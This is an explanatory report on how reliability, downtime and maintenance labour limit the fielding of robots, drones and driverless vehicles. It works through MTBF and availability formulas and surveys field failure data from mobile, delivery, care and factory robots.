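# Reliability and Maintenance as Limits on Fielding Robots, Drones and Driverless Vehicles

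## Failure, repair and availability: the basic measures

Reliability engineering is the study of how often machines fail, how long they stay out of action and what it costs to keep them working. *Assessing Product Reliability*, an online handbook from the US standards agency NIST, traces the field's mathematics to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who used it to set profitable rates. Engineers now apply the same methods to aircraft, disk drives and cars, and to autonomous machines such as robots, drones, uncrewed ships and driverless vehicles. Autonomous machines break, wear out and get stuck like any others, but they have no operator at hand to tighten a bolt or free a wheel, so somebody has to go to them, help them remotely or replace them.

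A machine that can do a task may still not be worth fielding. Suppose a robot unloads lorries as fast as a person through two shifts a day, but fails about once a shift, and each repair takes a technician four hours. The owner no longer needs two unloaders, but has to hire one technician, probably at higher pay, and also pay for the robot.

Expensive and well-supported machines run into the same trouble. In June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported on the F-35 fighter jet. Only one F-35 in four was fully mission capable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, and programme officials told the auditors that the services had prioritised buying jets over building depots and repair capacity. The F-35 has a pilot, but none of the problems described depends on that. For humanoid robots, McKinsey's *Turning humanoid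 supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* already treats it as settled that they will work, and examines whether they can scale economically, and at what cost, speed and reliability.

### Definitions

A *failure* is an event after which the machine cannot do its job until someone or something restores it. A delivery robot with a wheel wedged in a tram rail has failed, even though no part has broken. An *intervention* is any human action, on site or remote, that an autonomous machine needs to keep working, whether or not a part broke. Both terms can be drawn more broadly or more narrowly. NIST notes that the reliability engineer and the customer decide what counts as a failure in each study, so two studies of the same machine under different rules will produce different numbers.

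*Mean time between failures*, or MTBF, is operating hours divided by the number of failures in those hours. Ten robots that run 100 hours each and fail 20 times in total have an MTBF of 50 hours. US defence testers usually pool the hours of several machines this way, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015).

*Mean downtime* is the average time from a failure until the machine is back in service, including any wait for people and parts. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a 1998 handbook on the reliability of electronic systems, divides a repair into locating and isolating the fault, taking the machine apart, exchanging the part, reassembling, aligning and checking. It uses a separate term, delay time, for periods when nobody works on the machine because of a supply or administrative hold-up. If a replacement gearbox takes three days to arrive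 and forty minutes to fit, the downtime is about three days.

*Availability* is the share of the time that a machine is able to work when its owner wants it. The handbook defines it as the degree to which an item is ready at the start of a mission when the mission is called for at a random time. This definition suits military users, who may need the machine without notice.

*Corrective maintenance* is repair after a failure. *Preventive maintenance* is scheduled work to avoid a failure. It targets degradation, which Zwingelstein (2026) defines in *Preventive maintenance* as a harmful change in physical condition that comes with time, use or an external cause. *Service life* is how long an owner uses a machine before retiring it as worn out or obsolete.

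*Sustainment* covers everything an owner spends to keep a fielded system working: maintainers, parts, depots, contractors, software support and upgrades. The nearest official category in US defence accounts is operating and support cost, which GAO (2026) describes as repair parts, maintenance, contract services and personnel. It makes up about 70% of a weapon system's total life-cycle cost. An autonomous machine would reduce some of the personnel cost, since part of that pays for crews. Of 36 sustainment reviews for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, 14 showed cost growth that the Department of Defense classes as critical. One test for critical growth is a rise of at least 25% in the cost estimate for the rest of a system's life.

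### Availability and the chance of finishing a job

Over a long period a machine alternates between working spells, which average one MTBF, and stoppages, which average one mean downtime. Hence:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean downtime)

With an MTBF of 100 hours and a mean downtime of 4 hours, availability is 100/104, or 96%. If each failure takes a machine out of action for 48 hours because parts come from abroad, availability drops to 68%, and an owner who needs 100 machines at work on an average day has to buy about 148. Doubling the MTBF to 200 hours or halving the downtime to 24 hours would raise availability to 81%, because availability depends only on the ratio of MTBF to downtime. Keeping spare gearboxes near the machines may cost far less than improving the gearbox.

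Both quantities have to be measured on the same time basis. If a robot works only by day and technicians repair it overnight, much of its downtime falls in hours when nobody needs it, so counting downtime in calendar hours would make the robot look less available than its owner finds it.

Availability alone does not show whether a machine will get through a particular job. A robot that stops for 15 minutes after every hour of work has an availability of 80%, and so has one that runs for 40 days and then spends ten in the workshop. A drone crossing an ocean needs the long spells. To calculate its chances, engineers usually assume a constant failure rate, meaning that a working machine is as likely to fail in the next hour as in any other hour of its life. The rate is then 1/MTBF per hour, and:

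Chance of running t hours without failure = exp(−t / MTBF)

where exp is the exponential function. For a machine with an MTBF of 8 hours, the chance of completing an 8-hour shift is exp(−1), or 37%. It is not 50%, as one might guess, because a few long runs pull the average up. With an MTBF of 100 hours the chance is 92%. To finish 99 shifts out of 100 without a failure, the machine needs an MTBF of about 800 hours, a hundred times the length of the shift. Fleets are more demanding again: if 100 machines each have an MTBF of 1,000 hours, the chance that all of them get through one shift is only 45%.

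### Why many good parts make a mediocre machine

Most machines stop when any one of their essential parts stops. To find the chance that such a machine survives, one multiplies together the survival chances of its parts, provided they fail independently. At constant failure rates, multiplying those exponentials amounts to adding the rates:

1 / MTBF of the machine = 1 / MTBF of part 1 + 1 / MTBF of part 2 + ...

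If a robot has 30 joints, each with an MTBF of 30,000 hours (nearly three and a half years of continuous running), the joints together fail at a rate of 30/30,000, or once per 1,000 hours. This excludes failures of the battery, computer, cables and software. Adding a single sensor with an MTBF of 500 hours lowers the combined MTBF to 333 hours. For the 30 joints together to reach an MTBF of 10,000 hours, they would have to average 300,000 hours each.

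*Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, 2005) works through this arithmetic for a pair of robots on Mars. Each robot's mean time to failure was 50,000 hours for the propulsion module, 40,000 for the computing and power module, and 30,000 for the manipulator. A day's drive used the first two modules for six hours each and the manipulator not at all. The probability that one robot would survive the day was 0.99973, and the probability that both would survive a six-day drive was 0.99676. At that rate about one mission in 300 would be lost, against a target of one in 100,000.

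They compared three remedies. Better modules would have needed a mean time to failure of 13.8 million hours, roughly 300 times what the robots had, which they judged infeasible. Sending a third robot met the target, with a probability of 0.999992. So did sending one spare module with robots able to fit it, at 0.999994, and a module costs much less to send to Mars than a robot. The spare-module result assumes a universal spare that can replace any module, which is a generous simplification. They expected a realistic set of spares to reduce the saving but not eliminate it.

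### How many technicians a fleet needs

Repair labour follows from the same quantities. Divide the hours a machine runs per day by its MTBF to get failures per day. Multiply by the technician hours that each failure takes, and divide by the hours a technician works in a day:

Technicians per machine = (hours run per day × repair hours per failure) / (MTBF × hours a technician works per day)

The lorry-unloading robot runs 16 hours a day, takes 4 hours to repair and has an MTBF of 8 hours. It fails twice a day on average, so repairs take 8 hours of labour a day, which is one technician's whole working day. With an MTBF of 1,000 hours, one technician could maintain 125 of these robots. The table extends the example, keeping mean downtime at 4 hours on the assumption that a technician starts work as soon as the robot stops.

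| MTBF (hours) | Availability | Chance of finishing an 8-hour shift | Machines per technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 37% | 1 |
| 100 | 96% | 92% | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 125 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 99.92% | 1,250 |

The last row is too optimistic because it leaves out work other than repair. The Department of Defense handbook's measure of maintenance labour includes both preventive and corrective hours, and preventive work soon makes up most of the total as failures become rarer. If each robot needs 15 minutes of cleaning and inspection a day, one technician can look after about 25 machines at an MTBF of 1,000 hours and about 31 at 10,000. Beyond a certain point, more reliable parts save hardly any labour unless daily maintenance also takes less time.

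Interventions enter the formula in the same way as repairs. A robot that never breaks but needs five minutes of human help per hour of running requires 80 minutes of labour over a 16-hour day, so one person working eight hours can support six machines. A robot with an MTBF of 48 hours and four-hour repairs needs the same amount of labour.

Actual staffing needs are higher than the formula gives, because it leaves out travel, training and days off, and a job that needs two people doubles the labor hours. The formula also uses averages, but failures cluster. If a technician's average load fills the whole day, broken machines queue when several fail close together, which lengthens mean downtime and cuts availability.

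### Failure rates over a machine's life

The formulas for availability and the number of technicians need only long-run averages. The survival formula and the rule that failure rates add up to a single fixed MTBF assume a constant failure rate, which real machines have for only part of their lives, if at all.

The textbook model is the bathtub curve, a plot of failure rate against age that falls, stays flat and then rises. The falling period lasts several weeks to a few months, according to NIST. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* attributes failures in this period to bad workmanship, poor quality control or too little running-in before delivery. In the flat period, failures occur at random, when a load exceeds what a part can bear because the load is unusually high or the part unusually weak. The failure rate then rises as parts wear out. Reliability Analytics' *Bathtub Curve*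 gives the example of transmission bearings, which eventually fail however well made they are, and the only way to prevent such a failure is to replace or repair the bearing first.

Replacing a working part as preventive maintenance helps only if an old part is more likely to fail than a new one. Where failures are random, the new part is just as likely to fail as the old one, and more likely if new parts are prone to early failures. Scheduled replacement can therefore be worthwhile for a robot's gears, belts and bearings, but not for most of its electronics.

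An example from NIST shows how wrong the constant-rate assumption can be for parts that wear. About 30% of one type of automotive fuel pump fail within five years, at 800 hours of use a year. The pumps' average life works out at about 7,200 hours. From that average alone, a constant rate would predict that 43% fail in five years. It would also predict that 10% or 11% of the surviving pumps fail every year, whereas 3% fail in the first year and about 14% of the survivors fail in the tenth. A short trial of new pumps would therefore underestimate later failures, and a workshop staffed on the basis of that trial would eventually have too few people.

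Standard US defence analysis assumes that a repaired machine is as good as new, that every unit follows the same pattern of failures and that the failure rate is constant. The National Research Council considers it more defensible to treat many systems with a large number of parts as "as bad as old" after repair. For example, if a technician replaces one worn joint in a robot that has 30, the other 29 are still old.

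Some of the best public data on failure by age concern computer disks, which large operators run by the hundred thousand. Disks are sealed and kept in air-conditioned rooms, so their failure rates do not transfer to robots, but we can still use the data to test the theory. Schroeder and Gibson, in *Disk failures in the real world* (2007), studied replacement logs for about 100,000 disks and found that replacement rates climbed steadily with age from the early years on, with no flat stretch. Failures also came in clusters. In one supercomputer, nearly a fifth of all months saw 20 or more replacements, whereas independent failures at a constant rate would produce such a month less than once in 400.

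Newer disks behave differently. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* (2025) covers about 317,000 disks at the cloud storage company. About 1.3% fail in their first year, and the failure rate stays fairly even for most of their lives before peaking at 4.25% a year at an age of ten years and three months. In the company's 2013 data, the rate peaked at nearly 14% a year, at just over three years. Some of the improvement may come from changes in how the company buys and retires disks, since it now takes many out of service while they still work. The shape of the curve evidently depends on the product generation and the setting, so nobody can assume that a new machine will follow it.

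### How a published MTBF can mislead

Manufacturers often publish a mean time between failures (MTBF), and buyers often assume it covers more than it does. The figure may apply only to a component. A robot whose joint has an MTBF of 30,000 hours may itself have an MTBF of 1,000 hours, and a whole production cell fails more often than the robot inside it. The Robot Report, a trade publication, cites a mean time to failure of 87 minutes for robot cells, although the robots in them rarely break.

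The hours behind an MTBF also need checking, because some records count every hour the power is on and others count only working hours. If a robot is powered for 20 hours a day and works for five of them, an MTBF of 1,000 powered hours is equivalent to 250 working hours.

The choice of which stoppages to count can change the result much more. A robot that breaks a part every 1,000 hours and gets stuck every 10 has an MTBF of 1,000 hours if only breakages count and just under 10 if both do. US defence tests generally count only failures that matter to the mission, but the National Research Council cautions that logistics planners should not necessarily ignore lesser failures, which can still cost a great deal to support. Makers and users may also disagree about whether a machine has failed. According to Schroeder and Gibson, one disk maker found nothing wrong with 43% of the disks that customers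 returned.

That disagreement explains only part of the gap Schroeder and Gibson found between datasheets and experience. A datasheet figure of 1,000,000 hours implies that 0.88% of disks fail each year. Customers replaced about 3%, or 3.4 times as many. After Schroeder and Gibson scaled the replacements down to allow for healthy disks, most of the rates were still more than double the datasheet's. Operating conditions are a likely cause of the rest, since makers derive their figures from stress tests that assume certain temperatures, workloads and handling. The National Research Council says that no system has a single true MTBF, because reliability varies with the stresses on a machine, its maintenance and its past use. For mobile robots, *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) proposed a mean time to failure that changes with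 operating conditions, which is more realistic than using the same figure for carpet and gravel.

MTBF describes how often machines fail during the flat middle of the bathtub curve, as Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* makes clear. It is most often misread as a lifespan, but wear-out is a separate phase with its own timing. If 1,000 new machines run for 1,000 hours each, or about six weeks, and ten of them fail, the MTBF is 100,000 hours. That is more than 11 years of continuous running, yet all the machines could wear out at 5,000 hours. Backblaze's disks ran for 115,638,676 disk-days in 2025 with 4,317 failures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report*. That gives an MTBF of about 643,000 hours, or 73 years, although the company has only existed since 2007.

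## How often mobile robots fail outside the laboratory

Public failure records are far sparser for mobile robots than for computer disks. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida compiled the main early records between 2003 and 2005, when most mobile robots were still unreliable. *Planning to Fail*, a Carnegie Mellon work on robot reliability, describes graduate students or engineers carefully tending such robots in the days and hours before a brief demonstration.

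Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, followed 13 robots of seven models for two years in various environments. The mean time between failures was 8 hours, and availability was under 50%. The average stoppage must therefore have lasted longer than the average working spell of 8 hours. If time between failures and availability were both measured in working hours, a robot that failed at the end of one day typically missed the whole of the next.

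Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, extended the work to 15 robots and three years. The MTBF rose to 24 hours, but availability was still only 54%, which implies a mean downtime of about 20 hours. Long stoppages were evidently as much of a problem as the failures themselves, since availability would have reached 75% if the average stoppage had lasted 8 hours. They warned that repair times and downtimes varied too widely for the averages to predict future failures. A few long waits for parts can produce a mean downtime of 20 hours even if most repairs take one hour.

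Military and rescue trials gave similar results. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) pooled ten studies of uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), covering 15 models. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, and eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. Carlson's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), reported a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. At a constant failure rate, a robot with an MTBF of 6 hours has a 72% chance of completing a two-hour search, and one with an MTBF of 20 hours has a 90% chance. One trial, PANTHER, had 35 failures in 32 days. If a single vehicle ran for eight hours a day, its MTBF was 7.3 hours.

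### A taxonomy of field failures

Carlson and Murphy classified failures by cause, impact and repairability. Causes are either physical (a fault in the robot) or human. Carlson's thesis divides human failures into slips and mistakes, terms from research on human error. Pressing the wrong button when trying to stop the robot is a slip, while deliberately sending it up a slope it cannot climb is a mistake. Slips were more common in her examples, which suggests that clearer controls would have helped more than better planning.

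Impact describes whether a failure stops the robot's task. In one of the studies Carlson examined, 94% of failures suspended the task until the robot was repaired. Repairability describes whether people can fix the robot where it is. In two of her sources, they could fix two-thirds of the failures this way, so a technician on the spot with tools and spares could have dealt with many of them.

The studies disagree about which part of the robot caused the most failures, and improving any single part would not have made these robots reliable. In the 2003 records, the platform accounted for 42% of field robots' failures and the control system for 29%. A year later the control system was the largest source, at 32%. In one of the pooled studies, 50% of failures came from effectors, which are the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, such as motors, tracks and grippers. In another,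 the control system accounted for 54%.

### How the field damages a robot

When a robot drops off a kerb or a lump of rubble, the shock travels through the frame into brackets, circuit boards and plugs. Much of the damage comes from repeated small movements, which crack plastic and solder and loosen the plugs. A loose plug is harder to trace than a snapped bracket because the contact is intermittent, and the robot may run perfectly on the workbench.

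*ALFRED* (Johnson, Quail and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot with an arm, built to survey plants. Parts of an early version's 3D-printed plastic cage broke during assembly. The team replaced the cage with an aluminium frame, which has had no structural failure in two years. On the latest version, a loose power connector intermittently cut power to the network equipment until the team fitted a threaded one.

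Tracked robots can also lose a track. A stone or a piece of cable wedges between the track and a wheel, the track rides up, and the next sharp turn pulls it off. The robot can then do little more than circle. Refitting the track may take only minutes, but somebody has to reach the robot first, which may be impossible in a collapsed building.

Dust and water get in through vents, seams and the gaps around turning shafts. Grit wears bearings, and water shorts circuits or slowly corrodes contacts. To get into the Crandall Canyon mine, a robot that Murphy used had to fit through a borehole 22 cm wide, descend a heap of mining waste and cross a shallow pool of groundwater and drilling fluid, according to the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems. Manufacturers state a machine's protection with an ingress code, in which the first digit refers to solids and the second to water. The base of Johnson's robot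 is rated IP22, which means protection against little more than fingers and dripping water, so the team never worked in the rain. The four-legged ANYmal, made by the Swiss company ANYbotics, is rated IP67, which means it keeps out dust and can survive brief immersion.

Sealing a robot makes it harder to cool. Johnson and colleagues found that their printed camera housings restricted airflow, and the cameras overheated in long sessions until the team added vents. Processors slow down when hot to prevent damage, which can disrupt software that needs results on time. The symptom may then look like a navigation error, hours after the temperature began to rise.

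Batteries usually lose capacity before they fail. Halfway through the monthly forest surveys, one of the robot's two batteries had degraded until a charge lasted about 30 minutes. That was enough for roughly five of the 33 passes in a full survey, so a survey that had taken one day took three. Rain and strong wind had already left few usable days that winter. The team bought a replacement battery and a portable generator, and completed every monthly survey. It had also designed the robot for quick repair. Replacing a damaged strut or panel took minutes, though replacing a printed part took a working day. When a sensor mount broke, the team replaced it the next day.

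Carlson and Murphy listed short radio range and insufficient video bandwidth among the common causes of failure. Walls, earth and foliage weaken radio signals. Video needs far more bandwidth than simple commands, so an operator driving by camera may lose the picture while the robot can still receive commands. A robot that navigates by itself depends less on a radio link, although its operators may still want one to monitor it.

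Human errors often begin during setup. *Faulty Coffees* (2026), a study of a robot barista in public use, reports that the morning start-up instructions omitted a step. Staff could not continue until they learned to reset the system with a switch at the back. Later the coffee machine broke down, and a researcher had to repair it. In both cases the robot arm could not serve coffee, although nothing in the arm had broken.

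### Weeks of running indoors

Robots face no rain or rubble inside a building, and one that can recharge itself may run there for weeks. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues put wheeled robots into offices in England and a care home in Vienna (*The STRANDS Project*, 2016). The robots checked fire doors, guided visitors and returned to their chargers unaided.

The project measured *total system lifetime*, the time a robot remains available for autonomous work. The count restarts after an unrecoverable failure, or after an unrequested expert intervention that people on site could not easily have made themselves. A robot could have a long lifetime while sitting idle on its charger, so the project also reported an *autonomy percentage*, the share of the robot's permitted working hours spent on tasks.

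In 2014 the longest run was about seven days, and software crashes ended most runs. In 2015 the longest runs lasted 15 days in the care home and 28 days in the office. Over both years, 43 runs totaled 104 days, an average of 58 hours each. The autonomy percentage ranged from 18% to 54% across deployments. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. Another run ended when a decorator switched the robot off.

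Total system lifetime resets only when a robot needs an expert, so it leaves out a good deal of help from other people. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a safety circuit cut the drive, and the robot had to ask people nearby to push it clear. In 2015 the robots recovered from a pressed bumper 177 times in about 62 days of running. If each recovery took a push, people had to free a robot about once every eight and a half hours, day and night. If every intervention counted, the 28-day run would have been a series of much shorter ones.

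In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) describe running Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, for 35 days beside the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire. Twice a day it walked an inspection round, taking pictures and measuring temperature, humidity and gamma radiation.

People intervened 16 times. Ten interventions were minor, a category that covers normal use, such as editing the map, and software faults that did not affect the robot's work. One was serious, meaning that it involved a change during operation or a restart of a small part of the system. Five were "fatal", meaning that the entire software or the hardware had to be restarted. All five happened because a program sometimes shut everything down when operators reconnected. Excluding minor interventions, the mean time between interventions was 140 hours.

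### Why 140 hours and 8 hours are not comparable

The AutoInspect figure of 140 hours is more than seventeen times the 2003 figure of 8 hours, but it counts elapsed time, dividing the 840 hours in 35 days by six non-minor interventions. The robot was on missions for only 19.5 of the 840 hours. Counting only mission time, it needed a non-minor intervention every 3.3 hours and an intervention of any kind every 1.2 hours.

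Counting only mission time overstates the failure rate, because the software also runs while the robot sits on its dock. At a test facility the year before, the same system had a location-tracking bug that appeared only after it had run for a long time and heat had slowed the processor. The legs wear mainly when the robot walks, so a single average obscures the difference between software faults, which are better measured against elapsed hours, and mechanical faults, which are better measured against walking hours.

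The two studies also counted different events. Carlson and Murphy counted failures of several robot models in varied surroundings, while Staniaszek and colleagues counted changes that people made to one robot on a route it had already mapped. Six events are also very few, and five of them had the same cause. Even if all six had been independent, the true mean could plausibly have been anywhere from about 65 to 380 hours.

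The interval between failures shrinks to minutes when the terrain is harder and every operator takeover counts as a failure. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) sent ANYmal robots to map forests in Finland, Switzerland and the UK, and logged each time the safety operator took over. In 16 missions totalling 2 hours 50 minutes, the operator took over 67 times, or about once every two and a half minutes, mainly because the planning software could not find a path or make progress. Most takeovers lasted less than 20 seconds, so the robots still drove themselves about 90% of the time, but an operator who has to step in every few minutes cannot do much else in between.

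| Record | What ends an interval | Time counted | Mean interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy, 13 robots | Failure | Operating hours | 8 hours |
| Hawes and colleagues, 43 runs | Unrecoverable failure or expert help | Elapsed, with charging | 58 hours |
| Staniaszek and colleagues, JET | Non-minor intervention | Elapsed, with charging | 140 hours |
| Staniaszek and colleagues, JET | Non-minor intervention | Missions only | 3.3 hours |
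| Mattamala and colleagues, forests | Any operator takeover | Missions only | 2.5 minutes |

Robotics researchers may also be counting idle time when they report how long their own machines run between failures. Wienke and Wrede surveyed them in 2015 about the mean time between failures of their systems and published the answers in *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (2017). Some researchers gave figures of minutes or a few hours, and others gave days or weeks. Wienke and Wrede suspected that the second group might have included idle time, although the question specified operating time. That group's systems may instead have been closer to finished products. The survey could not show which explanation was right, and its 61 complete responses relied on memory and came mostly from universities.

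### Delivery and care robots

Delivery robots provide some of the largest recent fleet figures. Serve Robotics, which runs them on US city pavements, stated that as of January 2024 it had to send someone to repair or retrieve a robot in fewer than one case in 500. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of robot navigation, uses this figure as source data. If the cases are deliveries and a robot makes ten a day, it needs a visit less than once every 50 days on average, but a fleet of 500 could still need nearly ten visits a day.

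Besides those visits, the robots need remote help. In the same statement, Serve estimated that its robots could navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously, with remote operators assisting at some crossings and blocked paths. *Robotics and Edge AI*, a page from NVIDIA, which supplies the robots' computers, gives a 99.8% completion rate for more than 100,000 deliveries. That rate doesn't measure how often a person had to help.

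The size of a fleet is also a poor guide to how much of it works. According to BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot*, an average of 547 Serve robots made deliveries each day in the last quarter of 2025. Together they were ready for orders for 6,676 hours a day, or about 12 hours each, compared with 8 hours each a year earlier. The Robot Report's *Serve Robotics has deployed 2,000+ delivery robots across the U.S* (2025) gives a total of more than 2,000 robots deployed by December. The ratio of these two figures does not measure availability, because the fleet was growing quickly and a robot can be idle because it needs charging or repair, or because it has no market to work in. Calculating availability would require knowing how many robots Serve wanted to use each day but could not.

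Care robots operate in smaller numbers and further from a workshop. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, note that trained staff in a care home can reset or reposition a device, while private households often have to manage alone or with remote support. They recommend judging such robots partly by recovery time after faults and staff workload. Antony, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing M*, report that researchers running long studies of social robots spend substantial effort keeping the hardware reliable. Few of these robots can be maintained remotely, so faults require a visit. Manufacturers have also repeatedly discontinued models that researchers relied on, which can end a robot's service life before it wears out.

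Much of this labour goes unrecorded. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 research papers that mention "robot wranglers", the people who set up, charge, reset and watch over robots. Most of the literature mentions their work only in passing. Some wranglers are graduate students who keep experiments running. A study that omits wranglers' hours makes its robot look more independent than it was.

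### Which causes have receded

Legged robots have become much sturdier. Mattamala and colleagues judged the hardware mature enough for branches, mud and undergrowth, though they wanted longer legs and different feet for dense summer growth. Staniaszek and colleagues attributed none of the interventions at JET to the core systems. More ordinary software faults, such as programs that crash or lose track of the robot's position, seem to have replaced the unstable control systems that Carlson and Murphy reported.

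Limited radio range is still a nuisance, but it no longer has to stop a robot. The forest robots' built-in Wi-Fi was too weak for operators to follow a mission, so Mattamala and colleagues set up a mesh network, usually of four relay units. At JET, the robot ran all its navigation software on board and needed the network only to receive commands.

Faults remain common even with operators at hand. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run in which 96 robots made 9,834 task attempts and 22 of the robots had a total of 30 faults. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 robots were carrying out actions at any moment, though resets and operators' breaks account for some of the idle time.

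The apparent decline in mechanical failures may be partly due to short operating times. The JET robot walked for less than 20 hours and the forest robots for less than three, which is too little to wear out a joint. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) describes a longer deployment, in which two units of an android said goodbye to visitors at Expo 2025 in Osaka. They ran for about 1,131 hours in total over six months. Motors and other mechanical parts had problems, and critical failures closed the exhibit for several days at a time. Two weeks before the end, the batteries could no longer last the day, and the team switched to external power.

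## Why factory robots run for years and what still stops them

A robot arm in a car factory meets none of the kerbs, rain or rubble that damage mobile robots. Installers bolt its base to a concrete floor, so it cannot fall over or get stuck. It draws steady mains power and has no battery to run down. Engineers know what it will lift and what path it will follow, so they can choose an arm with strength to spare. The arm then repeats the same motion for years, so maintainers, who work in the same building, know where to expect wear.

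Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, reports that manufacturers claim a mean time between failures of 40,000 to 100,000 hours for factory robot arms. He quotes a claim that a new robot will run for up to 43 years before it fails. Spreading 100,000 hours over 43 years gives about 2,300 hours of work a year, or a little more than one shift a day.

### How an arm reaches 40,000 hours

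A typical arm has six joints, each with a motor, a gearbox, a brake, a position sensor and cables. Because failure rates add up, each joint needs a mean time between failures of 240,000 hours for the six together to reach 40,000. Makers that produce the same few parts in large numbers have more chance than small makers to find the weak ones and redesign them. In the 1980s the British firm Hoover Universal bought special-purpose welding robots whose motors overheated and whose mechanical parts sometimes bent under load. Its managing director blamed low production volumes, according to *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies* (Jones, 1986), a doctoral thesis on robots in British factories.

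Large users can do some of this work themselves. Sakai and Amasaka (2007), in *The robot reliability design and improvement method*, analysed the defects of Toyota's robots with the Weibull distribution, a statistical model in which the failure rate can rise or fall with age. They used the results to screen components, improve designs and estimate how long parts would last. Toyota applied the method in its factories worldwide.

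The long MTBF also depends on scheduled maintenance. Yaskawa Motoman's *Steps for Proactive Robot Reliability and Safety* gives a typical interval of 6,000 hours with the motors powered. The checks can include a torque test, which looks for irregular motion, and a backlash test, which measures play in the gears. ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance* describes a conventional schedule in which every robot is serviced once a year or after 20,000 operating hours, however hard it has worked. ABB sells a service that sets the interval from each robot's own data instead. Faster, lighter machines can need more maintenance. Schneider Electric's *Maintenance Plan* for a robot with parallel arms prescribes cleaning and a visual inspection every week, a check of the bolted joints every three months and a check of the arm bearings every six.

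Some parts wear out long before the claimed MTBF, so owners have to replace them on schedule. The manual for a small ABB arm, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Maintenance*, gives the gearboxes an expected life of 30,000 hours. The cable harness should last as long in ordinary material handling, but only 15,000 hours in harsh uses such as loading presses. An arm running three shifts a day, five days a week, reaches 30,000 hours in about five years.

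Robot makers are also trying to eliminate scheduled maintenance. FANUC advertises eight years without maintenance for the motors, gear reducers, cables and grease of its CRX arms, which can work beside people. The claim is based on accelerated life tests, in which engineers run parts under heavier stress than normal to produce years of wear in less time.

### The first 25 years

The earliest factory robots failed far more often. The first industrial robot was the Unimate, a hydraulic arm that General Motors put to work in 1961. *Designing robots for industrial environments* (1975) judged its design capable of averaging 400 hours between failures, with an average uptime of 98%. Those figures imply an average of about eight hours of downtime per failure. On a single shift, the robot would have failed about every ten weeks and missed a day's work each time. Customers may have had worse results,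 since the figures describe what the design could achieve.

Many robots in Japan were doing worse several years later. In September 1981 the magazine Nikkei Mechanical surveyed robot users, and *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) published some of the answers. The mean time between failures was under 1,000 hours for 75% of the robots and under 100 hours for 29%. Some makers insisted that reliability had greatly improved, but they claimed no more than 2,500 hours. One car factory had more than ten incidents a year in which a robot moved unexpectedly, such as an arm springing upwards during normal work. The factory traced them mainly to hydraulic and servo valves, position encoders, circuit boards and human error.

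Jones collected a more detailed record in 1983 and 1984, covering 70 robots in four British factories. Most of them did spot welding, and the rest did arc welding, gluing, routing or drilling. Jones counted a robot failure when a component broke, such as a cable, a fuse, a power supply or a part of the arm or control cabinet. By this count, the robots averaged 347 hours between failures. The hydraulic model failed every 53 hours on average, mostly because of power supply faults that took only minutes to fix. The best electric model averaged 1,600 hours, although that figure rests on only six failures. Makers were already moving from hydraulic to electric drives, which removed one large source of failures.

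The increase from 1,600 hours to a claimed 40,000 or more suggests a great improvement, but its size is uncertain because Jones's figure comes from factory records and the later ones from manufacturers. The early failures put buyers off. James Fleck's survey of British users, cited by Jones, found that 44% of attempts to use robots failed at first, and that in half of those cases the firm abandoned robots altogether.

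### What stops the cell

A robot arm does useful work only as part of a cell, which also contains grippers or welding guns, clamps, conveyors, sensors, guards and the program that coordinates them. Jones had workers log every production stoppage in seven such systems, some of them whole welding lines. They recorded 5,602 stoppages over 5,845 hours, about one an hour, and the systems lost 20.8% of their production time.

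| Cause | Share of stoppages | Share of lost time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, including the tool it carries | 29% | 41% |
| Other equipment | 33% | 35% |
| Poor quality or variation in parts | 16% | 12% |
| Failed welds | 11% | 2% |
| Everything else, including sequence faults and human error | 11% | 10% |

One fault in a control cabinet stopped a system for 172 hours, which inflates the robots' share of the lost time. Without that fault, their share would be 32%. Jones also counted welding guns and other tools as part of the robot, and problems with them caused more than a quarter of the robot-related stoppages.

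Jones calculated that the robots were available 99.2% of the time, yet a fifth of production was lost, partly because the robots worked in series. On each of two lines with 23 robots, faults stopped the average robot only 0.4% of the time, but a fault in any one could hold up the other 22, so the line lost about 9% of its time. Jones treated each stoppage as halting the whole system, which overstates the loss where some robots could carry on.

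The failure rate again depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Components broke every 347 robot-hours, but robots caused stoppages of any kind every 39 robot-hours. In many of these stoppages, the control system had halted the robot and somebody had to reset it.

At least 62% of the stoppages lasted ten minutes or less, and these made up 19% of the lost time. The 3% that lasted more than an hour accounted for 56% of it. A technician beside the line helps with the short stoppages, while the long ones require spare parts and people who can diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

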